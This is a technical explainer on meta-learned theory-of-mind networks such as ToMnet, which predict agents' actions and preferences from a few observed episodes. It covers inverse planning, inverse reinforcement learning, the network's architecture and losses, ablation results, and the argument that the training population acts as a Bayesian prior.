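# Meta-learned theory-of-mind networks that predict agents from few observations

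## Inferring what an agent wants from what it does

A theory-of-mind network is a neural network that learns from the behaviour of many agents how to predict a new one. Given a few recorded episodes of an agent it was not trained on, it outputs what the agent will probably do next and, in some designs, what the agent wants or believes. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, such as a character in a simulated maze, a robot, a driver or a person at work. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built the original network of this kind, ToMnet, at DeepMind and Google Brain and described it in *Machine Theory of Mind*.

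They expected such models to matter for value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. An assistant that acts for someone has to find out what that person wants, and people rarely supply a complete list. A network that could infer this from a few minutes of behaviour would be very useful. But it could also do harm if it had learned only to forecast behaviour, because it could correctly predict what someone will do and still be wrong about why. The main question about these networks is whether they produce estimates of wants that an assistant could safely act on, or only forecasts.

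### A gridworld and its vocabulary

Much of the research uses gridworlds, which are floor plans made of squares. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) uses one in which a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. Three trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, share two parking spaces on campus, so at least one truck is missing on any given day. A building hides the far space from the office door.

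The *state* is everything about this world that matters at a given moment: the student's square, the walls, and which truck, if any, is in each space. An *action* is one move, such as a step north. A *trajectory* is the record of states and actions over time. The *policy* is the rule by which the student picks his actions, and it gives a probability for each action in each state. The *reward function* assigns a number to what happens to him, for example 10 for eating at the Mexican truck, 6 for the Korean, 2 for the Lebanese, and −1 for every step he walks. His policy comes from the reward function and some process of planning, but an onlooker sees only the trajectory.

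Computer scientists use the term Markov decision process (MDP) for a world specified in this way, together with the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. An agent in an MDP knows the state, but the student cannot see the far parking space, so his problem is *partially observable* (a POMDP). He has to act on a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states he might be in. For example, he may be 70 per cent confident that the Mexican truck is round the corner when it is not. Rabinowitz and colleagues treat the reward function and field of view as part of the agent, and only the layout and its dynamics as part of the grid, so two agents in the same grid can want different things and see different amounts of it. The agent being observed is the *target*, and the network observing it is the *observer*.

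*Theory of mind* is psychologists' term for the human ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. The term dates from a 1978 paper in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. Part of it is understanding that another's belief can differ from one's own, and from the truth. Suppose a student walks past a Korean food truck, goes round a building, sees a Lebanese truck in the far parking space, and walks back to the Korean one. Baker and colleagues showed this path to 16 people, who judged that the student liked Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck round the corner, although there was none in the scene.

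### Running a planner backwards

*Inverse planning* is one way for a machine to reach the same conclusion. A planner takes a goal and a belief and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts from what the agent did and asks which goals and beliefs would have made a planner act that way. For goals alone, the calculation is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before the target has moved. P(actions | goal) is the *likelihood*, the probability that an agent with this goal would have acted as observed. The *posterior* on the left is the product of these two, divided by the sum of the products for all candidate goals so that the posteriors add up to one.

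The likelihood needs a *behaviour model*: a statement of how an agent with a given goal picks its actions, errors included. A model without errors would be useless in practice, because a single stray step would rule out the true goal for good. Researchers therefore mostly use the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are more probable and no action is impossible:

P(action | state, goal) = exp(β × Q(action)) / sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions

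Q(action) is the value of an action: the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and does the best it can afterwards. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks well. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. (Some papers, among them *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), write the formula with costs where this one has values, and then a minus sign stands in front of β.)

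For example, suppose the target wants either A or B, and the observer gives each goal a prior of 0.5. At a fork, the target steps left rather than right. Left is worth one unit more than right under goal A and one unit less under goal B. Let β be 1.39, so that exp(β) is about 4. The probability of stepping left is then 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 under goal A and 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 under goal B. Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.4 and 0.1, and dividing each by their sum gives a posterior of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

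The posterior matches the likelihoods here because the priors are equal. If the observer had started with a prior of only 0.2 on A, the same step would have raised it to 0.5. With equal priors, if the target meets a second fork of the same kind and goes left again, the likelihoods become 0.64 and 0.04, and the posterior for A rises to 0.94. How fast the posterior rises with each such choice depends on β.

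| β assumed by the observer | Posterior for A after one step left | After two steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.998 |

The observed behaviour is the same in every row. If the target's true β is 0.5 but the observer assumes 3, the observer will be 95 per cent confident in a conclusion that warrants only 62 per cent confidence.

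The Boltzmann model also treats every error as noise. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), a system that infers goals from written descriptions of behaviour, uses the model with the caveat that it covers only non-systematic departures from the best action. People also make systematic errors, such as taking the same wrong turning every day. A Boltzmann observer that sees this enough times will infer that the person wants something on that road. This would usually be a sensible inference, since a regular detour often does have a purpose, such as a stop at the shops.

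### Where the method comes from

Cognitive scientists developed inverse planning as a theory of how people understand each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum gave an early statement of it in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) and reported the main experiments in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). Volunteers watched a dot move through a maze of 17 by 9 squares and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked goals. In some mazes, a gap in the wall offered a short cut to goal B. When the dot went round the wall instead, people lowered their ratings for B early, and the model's rating for B also fell early, because an agent that wanted B would have gone through the gap. In another experiment, people saw several paths and then predicted a new one. Their answers had a correlation of 0.96 with a model that allowed the agent an intermediate stop,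 but −0.03 with a model that allowed only a single fixed goal. Whether inverse planning works can therefore depend on the form of goal that the modeller allows.

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), by the same group, extended the method to beliefs and gave the approach its name. The 2017 food-truck study tested it on 73 scenarios, and the model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. In a simplified version of the model, which assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlation for beliefs was −0.02.

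The fits to people's judgments are impressive, but nobody could check whether those judgments were correct, because the dots and triangles on the screen had no real preferences. The experiments are good evidence that people reason about agents roughly as an inverse planner does, and weaker evidence that either people or the planner are right about a real person. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people may expect rational behaviour from others even in domains where nobody behaves that way.

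Engineers in robotics and control developed a similar calculation, called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning finds a policy that earns high reward, while the inverse problem is to recover the reward function from observed optimal behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out this problem. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) replaced the single answer with a probability distribution over reward functions. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed a variant for near-optimal behaviour, in which the probability of a whole trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward. Inverse planning is still used. For example, *AutoToM* (2025) automatically builds a suitable Bayesian model for each question in a range of theory-of-mind benchmarks and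 then inverts it.

### Why exact inference is slow

In the fork example, the values of left and right were given. In a real problem, the observer has to compute them, and they depend on the goal. To find the value of a step under goal A, the observer must solve the planning problem of an agent that wants A. Each additional goal it considers requires solving another planning problem.

The number of hypotheses grows quickly. In a second experiment of the 2017 study, three food carts could stand in any of three places and two of the carts could be open or closed, which makes 24 possible worlds. The model computed a plan for each world and each belief the target might have started with. Each plan was a POMDP solution, and optimal planning in POMDPs is intractable in general, so the researchers used approximate solvers even on grids this small.

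Reward functions are harder to handle because they consist of real numbers, so they can't all be listed. Ramachandran and Amir's method repeatedly proposes a reward function, solves the planning problem for it, checks how probable the observed actions are under the result, and accepts or rejects the proposal. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) point out in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this can mean solving the full planning problem thousands of times. Their algorithm instead proposes values and computes the rewards from them, which avoids the planning needed to compute values from rewards. Computing the rewards takes little more than a subtraction, because the reward of an action is its value minus the discounted value of what comes next.

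Explicit inference can thus require much less computation than it originally did, but it still has to draw a long series of samples for each new set of demonstrations. This can be too slow for an assistant that is watching someone cook and has only seconds to infer what they want.

### Paying the cost in advance

*Amortized inference* does the computation before the target appears. In the fork example, among 1,000 simulated agents with β = 1.39, half with goal A and half with goal B, about 400 of the A agents and 100 of the B agents will step left. A network can then learn to output the probability of each goal from the step alone, with a penalty that is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. For "left", its output for goal A will settle near 400 out of 500, or 0.8, which is the posterior that Bayes' rule gave. At the moment of use, the network needs neither Bayes'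 rule nor a planner. The prior of 0.5 and the β of 1.39 still affect the result through the choice of simulated agents, where they are harder to see and change.

Realistic observers see more than one step of behaviour. They are trained on many small learning problems, one per agent, in which they see some of the agent's past episodes and predict its behaviour in a new one. Training on many such problems so that the next one takes little data is called *meta-learning*. Rabinowitz and colleagues chose it over inverse reinforcement learning and Bayesian theory of mind partly for speed, since an observer has to keep up with a target that is already acting. They also wanted the observer to learn how agents behave from examples, without a researcher hand-coding a noisy but rational planner.

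A year earlier, Baker and colleagues had suggested that deep networks might learn to quickly approximate their model's inferences. Unlike ToMnet, which has no explicit planner, their proposal keeps one as the target of the approximation, so anyone who doubts the network's answer can check it against the slower calculation.

### An action, a goal or a reward function

An observer can output a forecast of the next action, a probability for each goal, or an estimate of the reward function. Papers in this field sometimes switch between these outputs without comment, though an assistant can do very different things with each.

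At the next identical fork, the observer with a posterior of 0.8 for goal A should forecast "left" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which averages the probability of "left" under each goal, weighted by how probable that goal is. A network trained only on actions can learn to output 0.68 without representing a goal. An observer can also be nearly certain of the next action while remaining unsure of the goal. In the mazes of the 2009 study, the dot's early path was close to the shortest route to both A and B, so its next step was easy to predict, but people still rated the two goals about equally likely until the dot had passed the wall.

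A goal is a label from a predefined list. An assistant that knows the target's goal knows where the target is heading, but not what the target would accept as a substitute or how much effort the goal is worth. The assistant needs the reward function to work those out. With the numbers given earlier, the student gets 10 from the Mexican truck, 6 from the Korean truck and −1 per step. If the Mexican truck is five steps further away than the Korean one, he should eat Korean, because 10 − 5 is less than 6. An assistant that knew only that his goal was Mexican food would send him on the longer walk. A planner can also use the reward function to work out behaviour in a new layout, where a record of past actions may be no help. The drawback is that many different reward functions can produce the same behaviour.

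A model that predicts one output well may not predict another well. The food-truck study included a crude alternative that mapped features of the student's motion directly to ratings, without modelling his mind. It predicted people's judgements of his beliefs about as well as the full Bayesian model did (0.77 against 0.78), but did much worse on their judgements of his desires (0.62 against 0.91).

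The outputs also differ in how they can be checked. A recording of the agent's behaviour is enough to check a forecast of its next action, but not an inferred goal or reward function. For a simulated agent, the programmer can look up the reward that produced the behaviour, which is not possible for a person.

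## The architecture and how it is trained

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on recorded behaviour. Except in a late experiment on beliefs, the network received only a record of each target agent's behaviour, without the agent's reward function, policy or an identifying label. If ToMnet came to represent its targets' goals, it did so because this helped it predict their actions.

### One training episode

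Training consists of many encounters, each with one agent from the *training population*, the set of agents whose behaviour the observer learns from. In each encounter, a program collects a few episodes of the agent's past behaviour. It then puts the agent into a new maze, records another episode and cuts the recording at a random moment. The observer receives the past episodes, the new episode up to the cut, and the state at the cut, which is the *query*. The rest of the recording provides the correct answers, which are the agent's next move, the object it finally took and the squares it crossed on the way.

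In some experiments the number of past episodes varies and can be zero. The cases with zero episodes train the network to make a reasonable prediction about an agent whose past behavior it has not seen.

Each maze is an 11-by-11 grid. The network receives it as a stack of layers, one for the walls, one for the target's position and one for each object. The target can move in four directions or stay where it is. The program copies the target's action onto every square as five more layers, so the network can process the maze and the action together.

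### Three modules

The *character net* summarises the past episodes in a short list of numbers, the *character embedding*:

e_char = f(τ1) + f(τ2) + … + f(τN)

Each τ is one past episode, and the same neural network, f, is applied to every episode. It processes the steps one by one, then passes them in order to a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which keeps a running summary of the sequence. The result is only two or eight numbers, depending on the experiment.

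Because the network adds the episodes up, their order makes no difference. This suits a target whose character stays the same across episodes, but not one whose character changes. The sum can also grow as episodes accumulate, so its size can reflect how much evidence there is.

The *mental-state net* reads the current episode up to the cut, together with the character embedding:

e_mental = g(current episode so far, e_char)

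Its output has 32 numbers for every square of the maze, or 3,872 in all. That is enough to hold something like a map of where the target has been, which eight numbers could hardly hold. At the start of an episode, when there is no input yet, they are all zero.

The *prediction net* takes the query state and both embeddings, and it has a separate output for each kind of forecast. One output gives a probability for each of the five actions. Another gives, for each object, the probability that the target will have taken it by the end of the episode; the paper calls this consumption. The third is the *successor representation*, which describes where the target will spend its time from now on, with earlier steps counting for more:

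SR(s) = (1/Z) × sum over k of γ^k × [1 if the target is on square s after k steps, otherwise 0]

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and dividing by Z makes the values for all squares add up to 1. For example, suppose the target is on square A and will step to B and then to C, where the episode ends. With γ = 0.5, the three squares have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and dividing by their sum gives 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. With γ = 0.99, each square gets about a third. ToMnet predicts the successor representation for discounts of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, so its predictions cover both the next few steps and the whole remaining route.

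### The losses

A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a forecast was, and training adjusts the network's weights to make it smaller. For the next action, the loss is

action loss = −log(probability that the network gave to the action taken)

At the fork in the earlier example, the right forecast for "left" was 0.68. This forecast gives a loss of 0.39 if the target goes left and 1.14 if it goes right. When targets go left 68 per cent of the time, the average loss is 0.63, compared with 0.81 for an overconfident forecast of 0.9.

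The loss for consumption has the same form: for each object, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what happened, whether the target took the object or left it. For the successor representation, it is the cross-entropy between the true and the predicted distribution over squares:

successor loss = −sum over γ and s of SR(s) × log(predicted SR(s))

Training adjusts all three modules together to reduce the equally weighted sum of the three losses. None of the losses refers to the target's reward, so a network could reach the lowest possible total while representing what the target wants in a form that nobody can interpret, or without separating it from the target's habits.

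After training, the weights are fixed, and observing a new target changes only the two embeddings. Rabinowitz and colleagues call the weights a "general theory of mind" and the embeddings an "agent-specific theory of mind", and say these correspond to a prior and a posterior. The weights contain what the agents in the training population had in common, and the embeddings contain what the observer has inferred about the current target. The comparison is a little loose, because the posterior in Bayes' rule is a probability distribution, while each embedding in the basic design is a single point. Any uncertainty about the target therefore appears only in the forecasts.

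Acquiring this prior takes a great deal of data. The researchers trained on two million batches of 16 agents each for every experiment except the simplest, which used agents that act at random. In *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) report an objection by Julian Jara-Ettinger, one of the researchers behind the food-truck study, that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant, and that an infant learning this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. This is a good argument against ToMnet as an account of how children learn. An engineer may not mind, because the training happens only once. But nobody has records of 32 million encounters with people and of what those people did later, so in practice most of the training agents have to be simulated.

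### Targets that plan perfectly

The goal-directed experiment tested whether ToMnet could infer a target's preferences. Each maze had up to four walls and four different objects, all randomly placed. Taking an object ended the episode and gave the target a reward that depended on the object and the target's preferences. The target lost 0.01 for each step and 0.05 for each collision with a wall. Targets planned by *value iteration*, an algorithm that repeatedly recalculates the value of every square from the values of its neighbours until the values stop changing, so they always behaved optimally for their own rewards.

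In one version, the observer saw only a single step from each of up to ten past episodes. Its forecasts in a new maze improved as it saw more of these steps. Even when it had seen none, its forecasts were better than chance, because all such targets share some behaviour. For instance, they move away from corners, and a target shut in with one object will take that object, whatever its preferences, to avoid the penalty for more steps.

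To find out what the character embedding contained, the researchers limited it to two numbers and plotted 100 targets as points on a plane. The points separated by preferred object, and targets without past episodes lay in the middle. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained ToMnet only to predict the next action, so the network had learned to represent preferences without being explicitly trained to do so.

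The researchers describe this as effectively inverse reinforcement learning from a few examples. The rewards in this experiment were very simple, though, because the researchers drew them from a distribution that nearly always gives almost all the reward to one object. A target's reward function therefore specifies little more than its favourite object. Unlike the food-truck student, these targets have no real second choice, so we can't tell from them whether ToMnet would represent one. ToMnet did learn about costs to some extent, since it could distinguish targets that avoid long walks from those that do not in a further test.

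### Targets that learned their behaviour

Optimal planners are easy to predict, so Rabinowitz and colleagues next used neural networks trained by deep reinforcement learning as targets. These targets were competent but not optimal, and had their own habits. A target had to first reach a marked square, the subgoal, and then take its preferred object to earn the maximum reward. Taking any other object ended the episode without a reward for that object.

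The population had three species:

- Blind targets could not see the maze at all. They received only their last action and reward, which they could remember.
- Sighted targets without memory saw a window of 5 by 5 squares around them and reacted to whatever was in it.
- Sighted targets with memory saw the same window and could also remember what they had seen earlier in the episode.

ToMnet's input was the whole maze and four past episodes of each target. Without species labels, it learned to predict that blind targets would walk until they hit a wall and then turn, that sighted targets without memory would take whatever object they came across, and that sighted targets with memory would explore the interior and look for the subgoal.

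The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 targets and tested it on 120 others. The targets were less varied than these numbers suggest, because each set came from only 30 trained networks, ten per species. The researchers made four targets from each network by swapping the object channels in its input, so that a network that had learned to prefer blue now went for pink. They had also kept only the best 20 of 33 training runs in each condition before dividing those 20 between the training and test sets. The results therefore show how well ToMnet handles new targets made in the same way, but little about how it would handle targets made differently.

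An ablation, in which the researchers trained versions of the network without some of its modules, measured how much each module contributes. They also tested the complete network with the wrong embeddings, by shuffling them among the targets in a batch. These are the losses on the 120 held-out targets (lower is better):

| Version of ToMnet | Next action | Object consumed | Successor representation |
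|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction net alone | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With the character net | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With the mental-state net | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| With both, character embeddings shuffled | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |
| With both, mental-state embeddings shuffled | 1.20 | 0.23 | 2.33 |

An action loss of 1.12 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.33 for the action the target took, and a loss of 0.73 corresponds to 0.48. Both modules improve predictions of the next action. For the object consumed, the character net provides nearly all the gain, and adding the mental-state net reduces the loss only from 0.16 to 0.14. This makes sense because a target's past episodes show which object it prefers, while its next step also depends on what it has just been doing.

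In the shuffled rows, the network receives another target's character embedding, and the action loss rises to 1.69. Guessing equally among the five actions would give a loss of only 1.61. The wrong history was much worse than none, so a household assistant built on such a network could fail in the same way if it mixed up two people's records.

### A bottleneck on the embedding

In this experiment, an embedding of two numbers was too small for the network to train well. With eight numbers the forecasts were good, but the researchers found it difficult to see any structure in the embeddings. ToMnet could evidently forecast behaviour well without representing the agents' preferences in a readable form.

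They got a readable form by adding a *variational information bottleneck*, a technique that makes it costly for the network to store information. The character net no longer outputs a point. It outputs a bell curve for each of the eight dimensions, with a mean and a standard deviation, and the prediction net works from a random draw. A further loss penalises each curve for its distance from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

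bottleneck loss = λ × KL(curve for this target ‖ standard curve)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two curves are the same and grows as they move apart. The weight λ rose from 0 to 0.01 during training. For example, a curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 has a divergence of 2.3, which adds 0.023 to the loss at the final weight. Training keeps such a curve only if it improves the forecasts by more than that. A dimension that doesn't improve the forecasts returns to the standard curve. The researchers applied the same penalty to the mental-state embedding.

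With the bottleneck in place, the network used four of the eight dimensions. Two of them separated the three species, and the other two separated the preferred objects. The network thus represented ability and preference separately, although nothing in the training data marked them as different things.

For blind targets, the two preference dimensions correctly stayed at the standard curve. A blind target behaves the same way whichever object it prefers, so watching it cannot reveal its preference. ToMnet could still forecast the target's movements well without knowing what it wanted.

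The embedding also separated the sighted targets without memory into two clusters, a division the researchers had not known about. Comparing the forecasts for each cluster showed that one explored its mazes clockwise and the other anticlockwise, because the targets had learned either the left-hand or the right-hand rule for following walls. This is the best evidence that ToMnet can find real structure in behaviour without a list of what to look for, although the structure it found was a habit of movement. The researchers could identify the preference dimensions because they knew each target's favourite object and coloured the plot accordingly. Without such knowledge, it would be unclear whether a cluster reflected a preference, a habit or a limit on what the target can see.

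### Changes to the design

Rabinowitz and colleagues named two limits of their experiments that matter for any practical use. They tested only gridworlds, which are easy to control. Their observer also received the complete state of the maze and every action without error, whereas a person watching someone else often has to infer what that person knows that the watcher doesn't. Later researchers have kept ToMnet's general design and changed parts of it, in some cases to overcome these limits.

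One change concerns how the character embedding enters the forecast. In ToMnet, the prediction net receives it alongside the query state, so in the first layer it can only add a fixed amount to the input of each unit. Preferences often act more like a multiplication. A red door ahead makes a step forward more likely if the target likes red and less likely if it likes blue. A network with several layers can learn this, but Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, built it in directly. Their prediction net has the form

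h = σ(W1 × features(state, e_mental) + b1)

output = W2 × h + b2

where σ is a fixed non-linear function. A separate network calculates W1, b1, W2 and b2 from the character embedding. Researchers call these *fast weights*, because they are different for every target, while ordinary weights stay the same after training.

The targets in this study look for a key and a door of their preferred colour. They differ in colour preference, field of view and search method. Some walk at random, and others guess where the object is and go there to check. The table gives each network's accuracy, in per cent, at identifying whether the guessing targets were currently finding an object, going to it or picking it up.

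| Order of training | ToMnet | Fast weights |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of target mixed | 75.9 | 82.1 |
| One kind at a time, guessers first | 53.4 | 56.5 |
| One kind at a time, random walkers first | 46.6 | 54.6 |

Fast weights help in every row, and the two networks had about the same number of parameters. But for the next action, the gain with mixed training was only one percentage point (59.6 against 60.5), which is less than the variation between training runs. The order of training mattered far more than the architecture. ToMnet lost 29 points when it was trained on one kind of target at a time, starting with the random walkers. Unlike in the original experiments, the networks learned from targets that reported their current intention during training.

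Nguyen and colleagues also tested an observer with a partial view by adding obstacles that only the target could see. With mixed training, both networks lost about five points on predicting the next action and one to two points on predicting the intention. The loss is modest, but hidden obstacles restrict an observer less than a camera that covers only one room of a house.

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) adapts ToMnet from flat grids to animated three-dimensional scenes with walls, ramps and bridges. The adapted model, ToMnet-G, replaces the stack of layers with a graph in which every agent, object and obstacle is a node with a position, a size and a colour. A graph network turns these nodes into the embeddings. The model predicts the target's path, and training minimises the average squared distance between the predicted path and the real one. Each test pairs a video in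 which the target acts as its earlier behaviour suggests with one in which it does not. The model passes if its prediction error is larger for the second video, so guessing would succeed half the time.

ToMnet-G got 90 per cent of the pairs right on the types of trial it had trained on, about as many as a single human viewer (91 per cent). Its accuracy averaged 65 per cent on the held-back trials when the researchers excluded one type from training, and 71 per cent when they excluded a whole scenario. An inverse planner with a built-in physics simulator scored 96 per cent on familiar trials and 94 per cent in both harder tests. In one held-back type, the surprising video showed the target passing through a solid wall, and ToMnet-G rated that video as more surprising in only 5 per cent of pairs. The comparison somewhat favours the planner, because it starts with a model of physics and the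 assumption that agents pursue objects. Even so, ToMnet-G had apparently learned regularities of the training videos. In two types of trial, the target always moved away from the object behind the harder obstacle, and Shu and colleagues found that the network relied on this cue instead of the target's preferences.

Other variants change how the network stores or reads the past, or what it takes as input. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023) keeps past episodes in a memory and retrieves events that resemble the current situation, so it can use a rare but informative event without having to preserve it in a few summary numbers. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) encodes the history of states and actions with a transformer, which can relate any two steps directly, whereas an LSTM has to carry everything forward in one running summary.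 *ToMCAT* (2025), a system for teams, feeds the observer's own profile into the character net, because teammates adapt to whoever is watching and working with them.

*ToMCAT* and the fast-weights network both average the past episodes instead of adding them. The average of ten identical episodes is the same as a single one, so the embedding no longer reflects how many episodes it is based on. This doesn't matter when the number is fixed, as in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, which always used three. An assistant that has to hold back when it has too little evidence would need to get the count from somewhere else.

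Another way to make the output readable is to fix its meaning in advance. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), the network outputs a probability for each intention on a list, such as picking up an onion in the cooking game Overcooked. The game supplies the correct labels for training. This removes the need to decode an embedding afterwards, but the network can't predict an intention that isn't on the list.

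### Inference or pattern recognition

Some researchers doubt that networks of this family infer mental states. *Mind the gap* (2022) argues that shortcuts could explain many of the results in deep learning on theory of mind, because the tasks have been too narrow to rule them out. Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin examined the question with their own reimplementation, ToMnet-N, in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. To reduce the scope for shortcuts, they had ToMnet-N forecast one action at a time and build the path from these forecasts, removed the mental-state net, and trained the network on more varied maps.

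Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin then repeated the core experiments, including a test of whether the network predicts that a target will act on a false belief. ToMnet-N predicted the paths accurately, but they attribute this mostly to pattern recognition, because about 10 per cent of the training data consisted of false-belief scenarios.

They may be right, but their paper gives little evidence. It reports no accuracy figures and no comparison with a network trained without the false-belief scenarios. Rabinowitz and colleagues made that comparison for the original ToMnet, and its forecasts showed the same pattern either way. Removing the mental-state net is also a doubtful remedy, since doing so in the original ablation raised the action loss from 0.73 to 0.86. The held-back trials in *AGENT* are stronger evidence for the same suspicion, because the network's accuracy fell when the shortcut and the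 correct inference gave different answers.

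## The training population as a prior

Rabinowitz and colleagues compared ToMnet's weights to a prior. With enough training, the forecasts of a network that minimises a logarithmic loss (log loss), as ToMnet does, approach those of a Bayesian reasoner whose prior for each type of agent is that type's share of the training population. Whoever assembles the population therefore chooses a prior, even if they only meant to produce varied training data.

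### From log loss to Bayes' rule

The fork example shows how this happens. Of its 1,000 simulated agents, 500 step left at the first fork, and 400 of these want A. At a second fork of the same kind, 320 of those 400 go left again, as do 20 of the 100 that want B. That makes 340 out of 500, so a network that has seen one step left minimises its average loss by giving "left" a probability of 0.68. This matches the earlier forecast from the posterior of 0.8 for goal A. The network only has to match the frequencies among agents that went left, where goal A is already four times as common as goal B.

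Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give the general argument. Let θ stand for everything that determines how an agent behaves, and P(θ) for the share of such agents in the population. Let h be the history that the network has seen, and q(a | h) the probability it gives to the next action a. The average loss is then

average loss = sum over h of P(h) × [−sum over a of P(a | h) × log q(a | h)]

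The part in square brackets splits into two terms:

−sum over a of P(a | h) × log q(a | h) = H(h) + KL(P(· | h) ‖ q(· | h))

H(h) is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next action is to anyone who has seen only h. The network can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero only when the network's forecast equals the true frequencies, so the loss is lowest at

q(a | h) = P(a | h) = sum over θ of P(θ | h) × P(a | θ, h)

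with P(θ | h) ∝ P(h | θ) × P(θ)

Statisticians call this forecast the *posterior predictive distribution*. It is the same weighted average as in the fork example, but over types of agent instead of goals. The training population determines P(θ), which serves as the prior in Bayes' rule. θ does not appear in the loss, so the network can be trained without labels for agent type.

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced *prior-data fitted networks*, which turn this argument into a general statistical tool. *ZEUS* (2025) states the same equivalence between their loss and the divergence from the true posterior predictive. A researcher writes a program that samples artificial datasets from a chosen prior and trains a transformer to predict held-out points in each. Given a real dataset, the transformer outputs predictions in one pass. On some standard models, it approximated the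 posterior predictive orders of magnitude faster than the usual sampling methods. ToMnet works in much the same way, with agents in place of datasets.

Ortega and colleagues point out that if the target's type is in the population, the ideal forecasts approach the target's true behaviour as the history grows, but the posterior over types need not settle on the true one. If two types behave identically in every situation observed so far, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as at the start. This matters for an assistant when the types differ in what they want, because the observer can forecast perfectly and still have only the simulator's proportions for judging which want is the real one.

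### How closely trained networks follow the rule

The derivation describes the lowest possible loss, which a real network may not reach. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states that, to reach it, the network must be able to represent the ideal forecast and training must fully converge. The derivation also applies only to histories that can occur in training. For any other history, P(h) is zero, so the forecast has no effect on the loss, and the network's output depends on how it generalises.

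Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested how close small networks come to the ideal answer on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks, all simple enough for the researchers to calculate that answer. In one prediction task, the network saw a series of draws from three categories with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. After training on episodes of 20 steps, the networks made forecasts almost indistinguishable from the ideal ones.

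Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' memory with what a Bayesian would need to remember. For a coin of unknown bias, the numbers of heads and tails are enough, so heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads leave a Bayesian in the same state. They suspect that the networks stored such sequences as different states, which would not make the forecasts worse but would make the networks' memory harder to interpret.

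These tasks are far easier than predicting a person's behavior. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) notes that the episodes had a fixed length and that the experimenters reset the network's memory between them, so the network never had to detect a change of source. An assistant in someone's home gets no such signal when that person's priorities change. Mikulik and colleagues say that more study is needed on what networks learn when they cannot reach the ideal solution.

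Later experiments with transformers suggest when the approximation gets worse. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) trained a ten-layer transformer on regression problems from a mixture of sources. The transformer could approximate the ideal forecast in varied settings, but this became harder as the researchers added sources and dimensions. *Universal priors* (2026) trained transformers on problems whose prior came from a list of two, five or ten candidates. The network's estimates differed from those of the exact Bayesian method by much less than that method's own error.

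*Universal priors* assumes that, for inputs longer than those in training, the network computes an *α-posterior*, a posterior in which the likelihood is raised to a power α. If α is 0.5, 20 observations count only as much as 10. An observer trained on at most 10 episodes per target may therefore underuse the evidence from 100.

### Random agents with five actions

Rabinowitz and colleagues checked ToMnet against the exact answer in their simplest experiment, where the targets have no goals and ignore the maze. Each target chooses among five actions with fixed probabilities. The researchers drew these probabilities from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard distribution over lists of numbers that add up to one. Its concentration parameter α (unrelated to the α of the last paragraph) sets how evenly the numbers are spread. With α = 0.01, one target might nearly always go left and another nearly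 always go up. With α = 3, most targets use all five actions. We call the first group the habitual species and the second the erratic species.

For each species, the researchers trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 targets. It saw between zero and ten single steps of a target's past behaviour, each from a different maze, and predicted the target's first action in a new one. The exact forecast for an action that the target has taken n times in N observed steps is

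P(action | past steps) = (α + n) / (5α + N)

Before any observation, this gives every action a probability of 0.2 in both species. After one step to the left, the probability of left rises to 1.01 / 1.05 = 0.96 for the habitual species and 4 / 16 = 0.25 for the erratic one, a difference due entirely to the population.

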